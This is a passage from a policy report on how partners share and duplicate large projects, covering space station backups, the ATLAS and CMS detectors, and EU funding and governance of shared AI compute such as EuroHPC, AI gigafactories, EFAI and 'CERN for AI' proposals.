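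Estimates of how long it would take to revive the module varied. Cowing's NASA sources said 180 days. NASA told its auditors it would take about 24 months, and the laboratory thought even that was too short because it would have to reassemble the team. Meanwhile, Russia had postponed a fuel delivery from December to February, so the shuttle had to help raise the station's orbit. That left less room for scientific cargo.

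NASA also wanted a permanent American propulsion module in case Russia stopped delivering fuel. Boeing proposed one in 1998 for about $330 million. By April 2000 its estimate had reached $744 million, and NASA stopped the work that July after committing about $135 million. GAO's *Inadequate Planning and Design Led to Propulsion Module Project Failure* (2001) found that NASA had accepted Boeing's design before settling the detailed requirements. NASA then chose a simpler design that would have cost $1.56 billion over its life, but cancelled it too in March 2001.

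Even a finished module would have been a poor substitute for Zvezda. The second design would have had to return to Earth about once a year for fuel and maintenance, leaving the station without it for six months each time. It would also have sat at the front of the station, so controllers would have had to turn the station around before using the module to raise its orbit.

The auditors pointed to cheaper options, including buying more of Russia's Progress cargo ships. The station needed an average of seven tonnes of propellant a year, and each Progress could deliver two tonnes for perhaps $20 million to $30 million, including launch. On those figures, a year's supply would have cost about $70 million to $105 million, compared with about $260 million a year for the American module over its six years in orbit.

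In 2001 the main worry was that Russia would run out of money, and buying Russian ships was a sensible response. It would not have helped if Russia had refused to sell. Partners planning a backup therefore need to decide whether they are protecting against another partner running out of money or turning hostile, because the cheapest protection against a funding shortfall may depend on that partner's goodwill.

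### Getting crews up and down

The shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, and NASA grounded the remaining shuttles for almost two and a half years. During that time, Russia's Soyuz capsules carried every new crew to the International Space Station. Soyuz had a different design, was already in service and belonged to another partner, so the shuttle's faults could not ground it.

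Soyuz could not carry large modules as the shuttle had, though. The partners cut the resident crew from three to two to save supplies, and large-scale assembly did not resume until 2006. The accident also disrupted the barter between NASA and Russia. According to Bartoe, the accident's after-effects were one reason the agencies had to update their agreement on which services each would provide.

NASA retired the shuttle in July 2011, and for almost nine years Soyuz was the only way for crews to reach the International Space Station. In August 2011, a rocket closely related to the one that launched Soyuz failed while launching a Progress cargo ship. Russia delayed the next crew launch, and NASA prepared for the possibility of leaving the station empty. Progress and Soyuz were separate vehicles, but their rockets had enough in common for one failure to ground both.

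On 11 October 2018 a Soyuz rocket failed about two minutes after launch, when one of its side boosters hit the central stage. The main escape tower had already separated, as planned, but a second set of motors pulled the capsule clear and both crew members landed safely. This redundancy within a single vehicle saved two lives, but it did not help the three people already on the International Space Station, whose capsule could stay in orbit only until about the end of the year. Russia traced the failure to a damaged sensor and launched another crew on 3 December. A longer investigation could have forced the partners to leave the station temporarily without a crew.

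Dependence was expensive as well as risky. In 2020 NASA paid just over $90 million for a single Soyuz seat.

By then NASA had an alternative. In 2014 it had awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for two crew vehicles of different designs. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that NASA wanted one to be available if the other was late or grounded. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020.

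Boeing's Starliner did not carry anyone until June 2024. As it approached the station, several thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control of its movement. They docked safely, but NASA decided not to risk bringing them home in it. According to NASA (2026), the mission was planned for eight to 14 days but lasted 93, and Starliner returned empty. NASA launched the next Dragon with two of its four seats free for the astronauts, who came home in it in March 2025.

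In that emergency, Dragon met all the conditions for a good backup except that it too was an American vehicle under NASA's direction. This common ownership did not matter because the fault was technical. Starliner has not yet served as a backup for Dragon. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that Starliner's next flight will carry no crew and that NASA hopes to put astronauts on the following one by 2028. As of October 2026, the uncrewed flight was due in January 2027 (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026).

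Funding two companies was still a good decision. In 2014 Boeing was the more established contractor, and NASA's evaluators rated its proposal higher. If NASA had chosen only Boeing, it might still have been buying Soyuz seats when Russia invaded Ukraine. NASA does not yet have two working vehicles, so the benefit so far has come mostly from having tried two designs, as Nelson's work on parallel development would predict.

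Boeing's extra costs on the second vehicle passed $2 billion in 2025, and NASA put its losses from the 2024 flight at about $200 million. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticised the agency's decisions, saying that "Programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and had put the crew at risk. Wanting a backup can be dangerous if it makes managers reluctant to admit that the backup is not ready.

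### Three lost cargo ships in eight months

On 28 October 2014, an American rocket carrying a Cygnus cargo ship exploded seconds after liftoff. On 28 April 2015, a Progress cargo ship spun out of control after reaching orbit, and on 28 June a Falcon 9 broke up while carrying a Dragon cargo ship. The partners launched seven cargo ships in those eight months and lost three.

The three failures had unrelated causes, so the other ships could keep flying. An engine pump failed on the first rocket, the Progress was damaged as it separated from its rocket, and a strut broke inside the Falcon 9. Two Dragons and two Progresses delivered cargo between the first loss and the last. Russia launched another Progress five days after the Dragon failure, and Japan sent a cargo ship in August.

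The station also had a reserve of food and water. After the third loss, NASA said the crew could last until about October. Such a reserve is a form of redundancy that works regardless of which vehicle has failed or why, and this one gave the partners time to find out what had gone wrong.

The cargo service survived the loss of the Dragon, but stock could not replace the docking adapter on board, which the new American crew vehicles would need. NASA launched its second adapter in 2016 and had to have a third assembled, largely from spare parts, to restore the planned pair.

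These backups were different in design, already working and spread among several partners, which made them about as good as the station has had. But they were not fully independent of Russia. When Cygnus returned to flight in December 2015, it used an Atlas V, an American rocket with a Russian main engine. Starliner uses the same rocket, even though NASA funded new crew vehicles partly to end its dependence on Russia. The Atlas manufacturer had stocked enough engines before the invasion of Ukraine to need no further deliveries, but NASA will have to certify another rocket for Starliner when the last Atlas has flown.

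The American ships have since come to share a rocket. In 2024 and 2025 Cygnus flew on the Falcon 9, which also launches cargo Dragons and crews. When a Falcon 9 failed on an unrelated satellite launch in July 2024, SpaceX stopped flying it for about two weeks. A long stoppage would have grounded every American cargo and crew vehicle then in regular service. The partners had lost some redundancy without deciding to, as separate contractors settled on the same supplier.

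### Russia's only launch pad for crews

On 27 November 2025 a Soyuz lifted off safely from Baikonur, the cosmodrome Russia operates in Kazakhstan. About ten seconds later a service platform collapsed into the trench beneath the pad, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Russia's only pad for crew launches suffers major damage in 2025*. Russia had no other pad that could send people to the station, and it immediately cancelled a Progress flight planned for December.

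Russia had other pads for the same family of rockets, but none could take over crewed launches. According to NASASpaceflight (2025), Plesetsk is at an unsuitable latitude, Vostochny was not certified for crews, and Russia had retired the old Gagarin pad at Baikonur and handed it to a museum.

SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia’s Launch Pad Damaged After Soyuz MS-28 Launch* (2025) reports an early estimate by Zak that repairs could take up to two years. They took about four months. Russia launched a Progress cargo ship from the pad in March 2026 and a crew on 14 July, according to Pakistan Today's *Russia launches Soyuz crew to ISS from Baikonur* (2026). Soyuz crews now stay on the ISS for about eight months, so the break in crew launches was no longer than a normal mission. Another Progress reached orbit in November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Baikonur Cosmodrome*.

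If the repairs had taken two years, Dragon could have carried some cosmonauts, because it had a different design, was already working and was under American control. Progress would have been harder to replace. A cargo Dragon with extra engines had begun raising the station's orbit in September 2025, but it could not refill Zvezda's tanks. The station therefore got through 2026 mainly because Russia repaired the pad quickly.

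### Why the partnership survived 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised the possibility that a partner would deliberately withdraw its part of the International Space Station. Neither the American nor the Russian side could easily operate the station alone. According to Pakistan Today, American solar arrays power the whole station and Russian thrusters help keep it in orbit.

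Russian officials threatened several times to leave, and in July 2022 the new head of Roscosmos said Russia would leave after 2024. The next year Russia agreed to stay until 2028. NASA and Roscosmos had by then begun exchanging seats, and in October 2022 Anna Kikina became the first cosmonaut to reach the station on a Dragon. If one country's vehicle cannot fly, the station should still have at least one person trained to run each side because of these exchanges. They continued in 2026, when NASA listed the cosmonaut Sergey Teteryatnikov in the crew of its next Dragon flight.

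This may show only that leaving was too difficult, rather than that joint projects make relations more stable. In other science projects, governments often left when they could bear the losses. Within days of the invasion, Germany switched off its telescope on a Russian satellite. The European Space Agency ended its partnership with Russia on a Mars rover, and CERN, where Russia was never a member state, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024. ITER, which needs Russian parts, kept Russia as a partner.

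The station probably survived mainly because neither side could leave without losing it. A handful of projects is too few to be sure, and concern for the astronauts and decades of working together must also have helped. Still, being unable to leave can be useful, because here it kept a political crisis from immediately becoming a technical one and gave both governments time to reconsider.

The partners depended on each other but still disagreed about safety. For months NASA and Roscosmos argued about the cause of small air leaks in Zvezda and how to fix them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NASA Puts ISS Astronauts on Evacuation Alert Due To Worsening Air Leak* (2026). In June 2026 a cosmonaut planned to saw open a compartment that might have contained the source. NASA objected and told its astronauts to prepare for a possible evacuation. Billings (2026) reported in *Astronauts take shelter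 on the International Space Station because of air leaks* that they sheltered in a docked Dragon but soon returned to normal work.

Dragon let NASA bring astronauts home without Russia's help, which it could not do between 2011 and 2020. But NASA still could not replace Zvezda, the module that was leaking. NASA's auditors had noted in 2001 that the agency never designed the station to have a full backup for Zvezda, and 25 years later the station still had none.

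The cancelled propulsion module would not have solved this problem. NASA had planned to deliver it in 2005 and use it for six years, so it would have needed a replacement well before the invasion. A backup for a partner's contribution has to last as long as the partnership, and this partnership may last longer than planned. Turner (2026), in *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks*, reports that NASA and Congress want to keep the station running until at least 2032.

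### Two detectors and the Higgs boson

The physicists who built CERN's ATLAS and CMS detectors duplicated each other's work mainly to check results. If one detector broke down, the other could continue the search for new particles, but both were meant to run all the time.

The ATLAS and CMS detectors sit at different points on the Large Hadron Collider's ring and record different collisions. They do the same job with different equipment. CMS bends the paths of particles with one powerful cylindrical magnet, while ATLAS combines a smaller one with huge coils around the outside. CMS measures the energy of electrons and light in crystals, and ATLAS uses liquid argon. A separate collaboration of about 3,000 scientists runs each detector, although many countries belong to both.

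On 4 July 2012 both teams announced that they had found a new particle, which further measurements identified as a Higgs boson. Physicists had predicted it in 1964 as part of the explanation of why some particles have mass. The teams had worked separately and avoided sharing results in advance. CMS put the particle's mass at about 125.3 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) and ATLAS at about 126.5, both roughly 134 times the mass of a proton.

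Each team reported a signal of about five standard deviations. If no such particle existed, random variation would produce a signal that strong at a given mass only about once in 3.5 million attempts. Because both teams found the signal, it was much less likely to have come from a faulty instrument or a mistake in one team's analysis.

Multiplying the two probabilities would be wrong, though, because the teams used the same accelerator, the same theory and some of the same simulation software.

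Even two separate detectors can show the same false signal by chance. In December 2015 both teams reported a slight excess of pairs of photons, which hinted at another new particle with a mass of about 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. Neither signal was strong enough to count as a discovery, and by August 2016 both had disappeared as the teams collected more data. The second detector had made the false signal look more convincing, and a larger sample and a strict standard of proof corrected the mistake.

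The materials for each detector cost roughly 500 million Swiss francs. That is a lot to pay for a way to check results, but a second detector also records its own data and can make new discoveries.

### What each form of duplication achieved

The backup costs below come from the sources and are not directly comparable. "None separately" means the backup was already doing other work.

| Case | What was duplicated | Why | Extra cost | Did it help? |
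|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Control Module, 1997–2000 | Zvezda's steering and engines | Russia was short of money | $210 million planned, of which stopping early saved $100 million | No. It never flew and would have been ready five months after Zvezda's launch |
| American propulsion module, 1998–2001 | Part of Russia's supply of propulsion | Russia might stop delivering fuel | About $135 million committed to the first design | No. NASA cancelled both designs |
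| Soyuz after Columbia, 2003–2005 | Crew transport | Russia had brought its own vehicle | None separately at first | Yes, although assembly stopped |
| Crew Dragon and Starliner, since 2014 | Crew transport | One might be late or grounded | $2.6 billion for SpaceX on top of $4.2 billion for Boeing | Yes. Dragon ended dependence on Soyuz and brought Starliner's crew home, but Starliner is not yet a backup |
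| Cargo ships, 2014–2015 | Supply deliveries | Several partners and companies had their own ships | None separately | Yes, together with supplies in store |
| Baikonur launch pad, 2025–2026 | Nothing that could launch a Russian crew | Other pads were unsuitable, uncertified or retired | None | No backup existed. Russia repaired the pad in about four months |
| ATLAS and CMS, since 2008 | Particle detection and analysis | To check results | About 500 million Swiss francs in materials for a second detector | Yes. Both found the Higgs boson, but both also saw a false signal in 2015 |

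## Which states already share AI compute, and on what terms?

European governments have bought supercomputers together since 2018 through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body whose members are the European Union, participating countries and industry associations. It is the closest working example of a shared AI cluster, because its members already divide the cost of AI chips and the computing time on them. Its machines are small compared with those of the largest AI companies. The EU is now seeking bids for up to seven larger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. In December 2026, seven states launched a joint research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative.

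### How EuroHPC's members pay for a supercomputer

EuroHPC has ordered a supercomputer called LUMI-AI for Kajaani in northern Finland. It will cost €387.8 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). EuroHPC pays half, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland together pay the other half.

Under EuroHPC's 2021 founding regulation, the EU receives a share of each machine's hours proportional to its share of the cost, and the countries that paid the rest divide the remaining hours according to what each contributed. EuroHPC and the six countries are splitting LUMI-AI's cost equally, so EuroHPC should get about half the hours to allocate to users across its membership, and the six countries should get the other half.

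Funding also partly determines votes on the governing board. On supercomputer decisions, the EU has half the votes and the participating states share the other half. When a decision concerns a particular machine, the states' votes depend on how much each has paid towards it, so a country that gave nothing to LUMI-AI has no vote on how the others run it.

EuroHPC signed a contract for the whole machine with Bull, the French company that also supplies the Square Kilometre Array's data-processing hardware. The French state owns Bull, but France is not one of the six countries. Finland's Nokia will provide the data centre's networking, while the other five countries have no obvious industrial reward. They seem to be paying mainly for computing time, which makes the purchase much simpler than one where work must be shared strictly in proportion to each country's contribution. Buying the whole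 machine from one company also avoids ITER's problem of different partners making parts that have to fit together.

Stanciuc reports that LUMI-AI should have roughly ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI supercomputer and is due to be installed in the second half of 2027. It costs about $449 million, slightly more than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre. EuroHPC has shown that several governments can share a machine of this size, but it has not yet tried anything near the size of a frontier training cluster.

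EuroHPC's whole budget would not pay for one either. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the EU's contribution at up to €4.12 billion, provided the participating states at least match it. That money also has to cover quantum computers, research and administration.

Countries outside the EU can also join EuroHPC. Norway is a member, and Canada joined in October 2026. The regulation lets such countries apply if they are associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or with the Digital Europe Programme. An applicant must accept EuroHPC's statutes and explain how its own supercomputing or quantum strategy fits EuroHPC's aims. The governing board then decides whether to endorse the application.

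### What the public buys from a gigafactory

A regulation adopted by the Council of the EU in January 2026 allows EuroHPC to support AI gigafactories. The Council justified them by arguing that the next generation of frontier models would need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful public AI sites had. In July, EuroHPC opened a call for up to seven gigafactories. Each should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, according to the Associated Press (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

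A gigafactory of the minimum size, 100,000 chips, would use about 140 megawatts, assuming 100 kilowatts for every 72 chips. That is roughly a ninth of the computing load of Colossus 2, the largest known AI site in late November 2026.

The Commission estimated that each site would need an investment of at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an article by a European think tank. A consortium, usually led by companies, would build and run it. The EU could support the consortium in either of two ways:

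- It could pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. EuroHPC would then own the corresponding part of the equipment for at least five years.
- It could promise to buy access time worth up to the same amount, also for at least five years.

In both cases, one or more participating states must at least match the EU's contribution, and the consortium covers the rest of the investment and all running costs. The July call uses the second option.

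If a site's computing infrastructure cost €4 billion, the EU could promise to buy up to €680 million of access time, and the states would have to promise at least as much. The consortium would have to raise the full €4 billion first, plus the cost of the buildings, and would earn back €1.36 billion from its public customers once the site was working.

Governments carry less risk under this arrangement than ITER's or the space station's partners did. If the site is late or never opens, the consortium loses its own money. The governments lose time, but they haven't paid for a useless machine. They also avoid owning chips that may be out of date within a few years, but they have no equipment when the contract ends. If they had bought a share of the machine, EuroHPC could have converted its remaining value into more access time when it handed ownership to the consortium.

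A promise worth 17% of the equipment's cost may also buy much less than 17% of the hours. The regulation makes each public partner's access time proportional to its purchase, but it does not set the price of an hour. An operator has to charge for electricity, buildings and staff as well as chips. Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt site put the computing equipment at $26 billion and five years of owning and running the site at about $42.5 billion. If the operator sold time at cost, a purchase worth 17% of the equipment ($4.4 billion) would buy only about 10% of the hours. Adding the states' minimum contribution would bring the public share to about a fifth of the hours.

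### How much of the money exists

News reports differ widely on the public funding for Europe's AI gigafactories. McNeil reported €10 billion, which the Commission hoped would attract another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed.

According to Open Future, the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which ends in 2027, and member states must at least match it. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which its governments have yet to adopt. If member states match that too, the public total reaches €10 billion.

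At the 17% limit, €5 billion from the EU would support about €29 billion of computing infrastructure, close to the cost of seven gigafactories. The €1 billion already committed would support less than €6 billion, or one or two sites. EuroHPC could spread that €1 billion over more sites by paying a smaller percentage of each, but the smaller guaranteed income would do less to reassure investors.

The regulation also allows governments to take some of their matching money from their share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund or regional funds. A state could meet its obligation this way without raising new money at home, although it would have less EU money for other projects. Governments had to transfer any recovery money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026.

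### A national site with European support

The six countries behind LUMI-AI are paying for a machine that will stand in one of them. The gigafactory rules instead encourage states to fund sites at home. Before the call opened, each EU state that wanted a site had to commit to paying its share of any winning gigafactory on its territory. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest gigafactories, according to *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026).

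This makes the money easier to raise, since ministers can point to jobs and a building at home. It also means most sites may be national projects with a European subsidy. A state without a site could still get some benefit, because its researchers and companies can apply for the EU's share of the computing hours.

The regulation allows one gigafactory to span several countries. A single consortium must run all the sites as one technical system, with very fast connections between them. Each host country needs at least one organisation responsible for its site, and at least one site must be large enough to count as a gigafactory by itself.

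Each of these hosting organisations answers separately to the EU for the EU money it receives. The Finnish host of a Finnish–Estonian gigafactory, for example, would not have to repay money that the Estonian host had misspent. The consortium's members must also agree in advance who is liable for what. These rules are useful for any joint cluster with more than one host, but they do not remove the technical difficulty of training one model across distant sites.

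A gigafactory consortium may choose its own equipment suppliers through an open tender, or include a supplier as a member from the start. If it includes a supplier, the hosting agreement must contain extra protection against conflicts of interest. EuroHPC may also negotiate framework contracts for scarce components such as AI chips, and any consortium can buy through them. These contracts would give the sites some of the buying power of a common budget while letting them order different machines.

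### Who decides

The regulation divides decisions among EuroHPC's governing board, the governments that fund a particular site, and the consortium that runs it.

| Decision | Who takes it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The gigafactory programme, opening a call, choosing the winners, conditions for the EU's access time, framework contracts for chips | EuroHPC's governing board | The EU must agree, with at least 55% of the participating EU states, representing at least 65% of those states' population |
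| Matters concerning the public governance body of a particular site | EuroHPC's governing board | At least 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. States' votes are proportional to what they have committed to that site |
| Access agreements with entities outside the EU that might raise security or autonomy concerns, changes of control, moving critical assets out of the EU, major financial restructuring, a significant change of purpose | The site's public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site | The consortium needs approval in advance. The hosting agreement sets the working arrangements |
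| Everyday management | The consortium | Its own agreement |

If all 27 EU states take part, the Commission needs the support of 15 of them to choose a winner. The EU has a formal veto over the choice, as does any group of states with more than 35% of the population. No single state or pair of states has one, but the three largest could block a decision together.

A state has more power over a site it pays for. If the EU holds half the votes on matters concerning that site's public governance body, a state that provides all the national money holds the other half, so neither can reach the 75% needed for a decision without the other. Where several states share the cost, a state that pays more than half the national contribution can block a decision.

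The public body's approval covers who owns the site, what it is for and which foreign customers might cause concern. The regulation gives the body no explicit right to approve individual training runs. A government worried about a dangerous model would have to rely on the hosting agreement, which must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU. The protection this gives will depend on the terms of each agreement.

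Disputes over a hosting agreement go to the EU's Court of Justice. By 31 January each year, the hosting organisation must send EuroHPC an audit report showing how the EU's access time was used in the previous financial year. An annual report is enough for checking a bill but would come too late to stop someone from misusing a model.

### Who may use the hours

EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions for using the EU's computing hours. The hours are free for public bodies and for small and fast-growing companies working on their own innovations. Larger companies pay nothing if the work is part of certain EU-funded research or has won an EU quality label. The board also reserves hours for EU-funded research projects and can set special rules for strategic or security work. If one type of user receives far more time than demand justifies, the board has to correct the imbalance.

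A state can give some of its own computing hours to the EU, mainly for start-ups and small companies. These hours don't count as a contribution in kind, so the state has little financial reason to give many.

The EU can also give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models. EuroHPC would choose the projects through a competition open to the whole EU, and the winners must make their models widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses. This rule avoids an argument between partners over who may keep a copy. It would be the wrong rule for a model that could do serious harm if stolen, because so many people would already have the weights.

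For other projects, the regulation contains no general rule on who owns the models that users train. A company that rents computing time will presumably keep its model, as it would with a commercial cloud provider. States in a gigafactory share computing time, but partners in a joint frontier project would also have to share what the computers produced.

### What countries outside the EU can do

Every gigafactory must be in an EU member state, and EU owners must control the organisation that signs the hosting agreement. Companies from outside the EU may join a consortium in some cases, but EuroHPC can restrict or exclude them if their participation would conflict with the EU's security, strategic interests or autonomy.

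A government can improve its companies' chances of joining a consortium and using the sites by signing a cooperation agreement with EuroHPC. The agreement would set out whether companies under that country's control could do so. The restrictions would not normally apply to companies based there. Without an agreement, foreign companies may still be admitted if they meet the call's security requirements.

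These rules give Canada a limited role. As a EuroHPC member, it could help pay for a gigafactory and receive access time and votes in proportion to its contribution, but it could not host one. It would also have no vote on which bids win, because the regulation reserves the participating countries' half of those votes for EU states. Canadian researchers could apply for the EU's share of access time, which is open to users in countries associated with Horizon Europe.

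### The state of the bids

The European Commission counted 77 proposals, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, in response to an earlier, informal call that required little of companies. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*, a German press report on the official call, listed Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits among the contenders.

Formal bids have been slower to arrive. According to the *EAIF newsletter*, they were originally due on 12 November 2026, and the first sites were expected to open in 2027. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that nobody had yet submitted a bid and that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December.

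Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so having no bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence that companies lack interest. The postponement is a better sign that they were struggling. A formal bidder has to show that it can finance the site, which means finding billions of euros and enough customers for the computing hours that governments have not bought.

Opening a new site in 2027 now looks ambitious, because EuroHPC still has to select the winners, with help from independent experts and a financial institution, and then sign hosting agreements. Expanding an existing AI site might be quicker. The regulation allows such expansions and counts the public money already spent on the site towards the EU's 17%.

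### Will foreign companies fill the gigafactories?

The Commission's main argument for the gigafactories is that Europe depends too heavily on American suppliers. In a report that McNeil describes, the Commission noted that the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American and warned that this dependence exposed European data to access from abroad and could interrupt essential services. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called large-scale computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe". The gigafactories would only partly reduce this dependence, because they would still use American chips.

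Open Future objects that the same American companies could become the sites' main customers. The call describes gigafactories as "open to a global user base" and lets large foreign cloud companies act as anchor customers, whose long contracts help a site cover its costs. These companies may keep operational control of the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it. According to the call, those services may fall outside the site's general conditions on European sovereignty.

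The Commission needs such customers because it wants the sites to survive as businesses. According to the call, governments are guaranteed first customers, which makes lending to the consortium less risky. Foreign companies can fill more of the site while European demand is still growing. Bidders that depend on a few large customers must present a plan and timetable for attracting a wider range of European buyers.

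Open Future doubts that this will be enough. Data centre operators in Europe already lease much of their new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because long contracts with them repay the investment sooner. A gigafactory's owners would have the same incentive. The think tank also questions whether European companies, researchers and public institutions will need this kind of computing on this scale. It argues that by building the sites first, the EU is pushing European AI towards models that need them.

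The numbers strongly support the objection about foreign customers. If governments buy only the minimum, around four-fifths of the hours could be for sale to others. But the funding governments can refuse an access agreement with a foreign company if it raises concerns about security or autonomy, and their own hours remain guaranteed whoever rents the rest. A site full of American customers would still give European researchers more computing time than they have now, though it would do much less for independence. Governments might also find it hard to turn away a customer whose departure would bankrupt the site.

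The governments could buy more of the hours if they want more control. The regulation caps the EU's contribution at 17% but sets only a minimum for the states. Buying more would make the arrangement more like a public laboratory and move more of the cost back to taxpayers.

### A laboratory that borrows its computers

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closer to a joint "CERN for AI" laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a combination of public computing capacity and private investment.

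EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding totals more than €1 billion and that work should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

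According to Paperjam's *IA*, a report from Luxembourg, the seven states intend to pool their supercomputers but have not yet decided exactly what each will commit. Until they do, they cannot follow EuroHPC in dividing access or votes in proportion to contributions.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives the only figure for the total, 100 million GPU-hours a year. The number is provisional because AI agents write and publish that site's articles without a human reading them first, and this one summarises another outlet's report. It would equal about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly a ninth of the minimum for one gigafactory.

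That is still a useful amount of computing. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, a year's allocation would come to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took about a seventh of that. But EFAI's hours would be spread over several countries' machines, and the laboratory could not combine them into a single cluster for one large training run.

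The arrangement should suit many smaller experiments better than full-scale training. Le Fil IA reports that EFAI will do open research on new designs for AI systems, including models of the physical world. Researchers can test several designs at the same time on separate machines and compare the results, much as Nelson recommended for the early stages of a weapons programme. They would need a larger cluster if one design worked well enough to train at full scale.

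Computing time is a convenient contribution in kind, because the states already have the machines and each machine works on its own. It is harder to value, because an hour on a new chip may be worth several on an old one, and an hour that a laboratory can book in advance is worth more than one left over when other users have finished. The seven states will need an agreed exchange rate, like the accounting units that ITER's partners use for the components they supply, to prevent a country from meeting its commitment with hours that nobody wants.

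EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Neither the committee nor the laboratory's non-profit status settles who controls it, since governments, donors or an independent board can all control a non-profit. The private partners will supply most of the money, and the states will supply the computers. Either side could stop the work by withholding its contribution, so each may in effect have a veto, whatever the voting rules are.

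## What have people proposed for a joint frontier AI project?

EFAI has raised a little over €1 billion. Most proposed joint frontier projects would cost at least thirty times as much, and the proposals differ on who should own and control what the project produces.

Many people call their proposal a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. Some want a public rival to the commercial laboratories. Others want an institute that tests models, a secure European supply of computing power, or a joint project to train frontier models. The Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects using the label, according to a comment the poster left under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. The poster wrote the comment with help from an AI model, so the count is only a rough guide.

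### A European laboratory

The most detailed European proposal comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years on one research centre, called a talent hub, and one to five separate compute hubs. They argued that competitive models had become too expensive for any single European government or company. EuroHPC's supercomputers then had about 32,000 AI chips in total, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year.

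*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into an institutional plan, with about €25 billion of the money going to data centres. At Epoch AI's December 2026 estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about three-quarters of a gigawatt of computing equipment, or roughly 60% of what Colossus 2 has. This would be a serious training cluster in one place, but dividing it equally among five hubs would give each about 150 megawatts, hardly more than the smallest gigafactory the EU will support.

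The EU, member countries and private partners would provide most of the money in advance. Countries that hosted a hub could pay for their own infrastructure. The laboratory could later earn money by renting out spare computing time, licensing models, and giving companies some of the intellectual property in return for funding particular research programmes. Petropoulos and colleagues expect AI chips to last about four years, so the first €35 billion would not keep the laboratory running for long.

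Each member country would send a political representative to the governing board, and the European Commission might have an extra seat to break ties. Votes could depend partly on investment, and the founders would negotiate the size of the weighted supermajority needed for major decisions. The board would appoint the executive director and approve decisions to scale up or release models, but it would not handle daily management.

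Petropoulos and colleagues would put politicians rather than scientists on the board because they expect governments to seek influence anyway, and prefer them to do it openly. They also want to keep governments out of the funding of individual programmes, because each government might favour its own industry. ITER suffered from both backdoor lobbying and work divided to suit national industries.

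Britain, Switzerland and Canada would join the EU and its close neighbours as founding members. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work. Approved companies could license a model's weights in return for funding research. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory could keep the weights and run the model for customers.

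According to *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, which the International Centre for Future Generations published under its earlier name, an institute that can produce world-leading trustworthy models could give the EU a "multi-trillion euro market share". That depends on the models leading the world, which a cluster smaller than the largest commercial ones could not guarantee.

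### Would it need a treaty like CERN's?

The laboratory would be an EU joint undertaking, the legal form that EuroHPC uses. A joint undertaking can take money from the EU, governments and companies, admit countries outside the EU and pay competitive salaries. EuroHPC started work ten months after its formal proposal, whereas Petropoulos and colleagues expect an intergovernmental organisation like CERN to take years to set up. But they do not want to copy EuroHPC's restrictive hiring rules, and cite EU auditors who found that it had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36.

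Hoos and Irgens object that the Commission has borrowed CERN's name for projects that lack what made CERN work. They list six features:

1. an international treaty
2. independence from companies, individual governments and the Commission, with only public funding
3. one scientific and one political delegate from each member
4. stable funding that lasts for decades
5. people and equipment concentrated in one place
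6. researchers who spend time at the laboratory and then take their knowledge home

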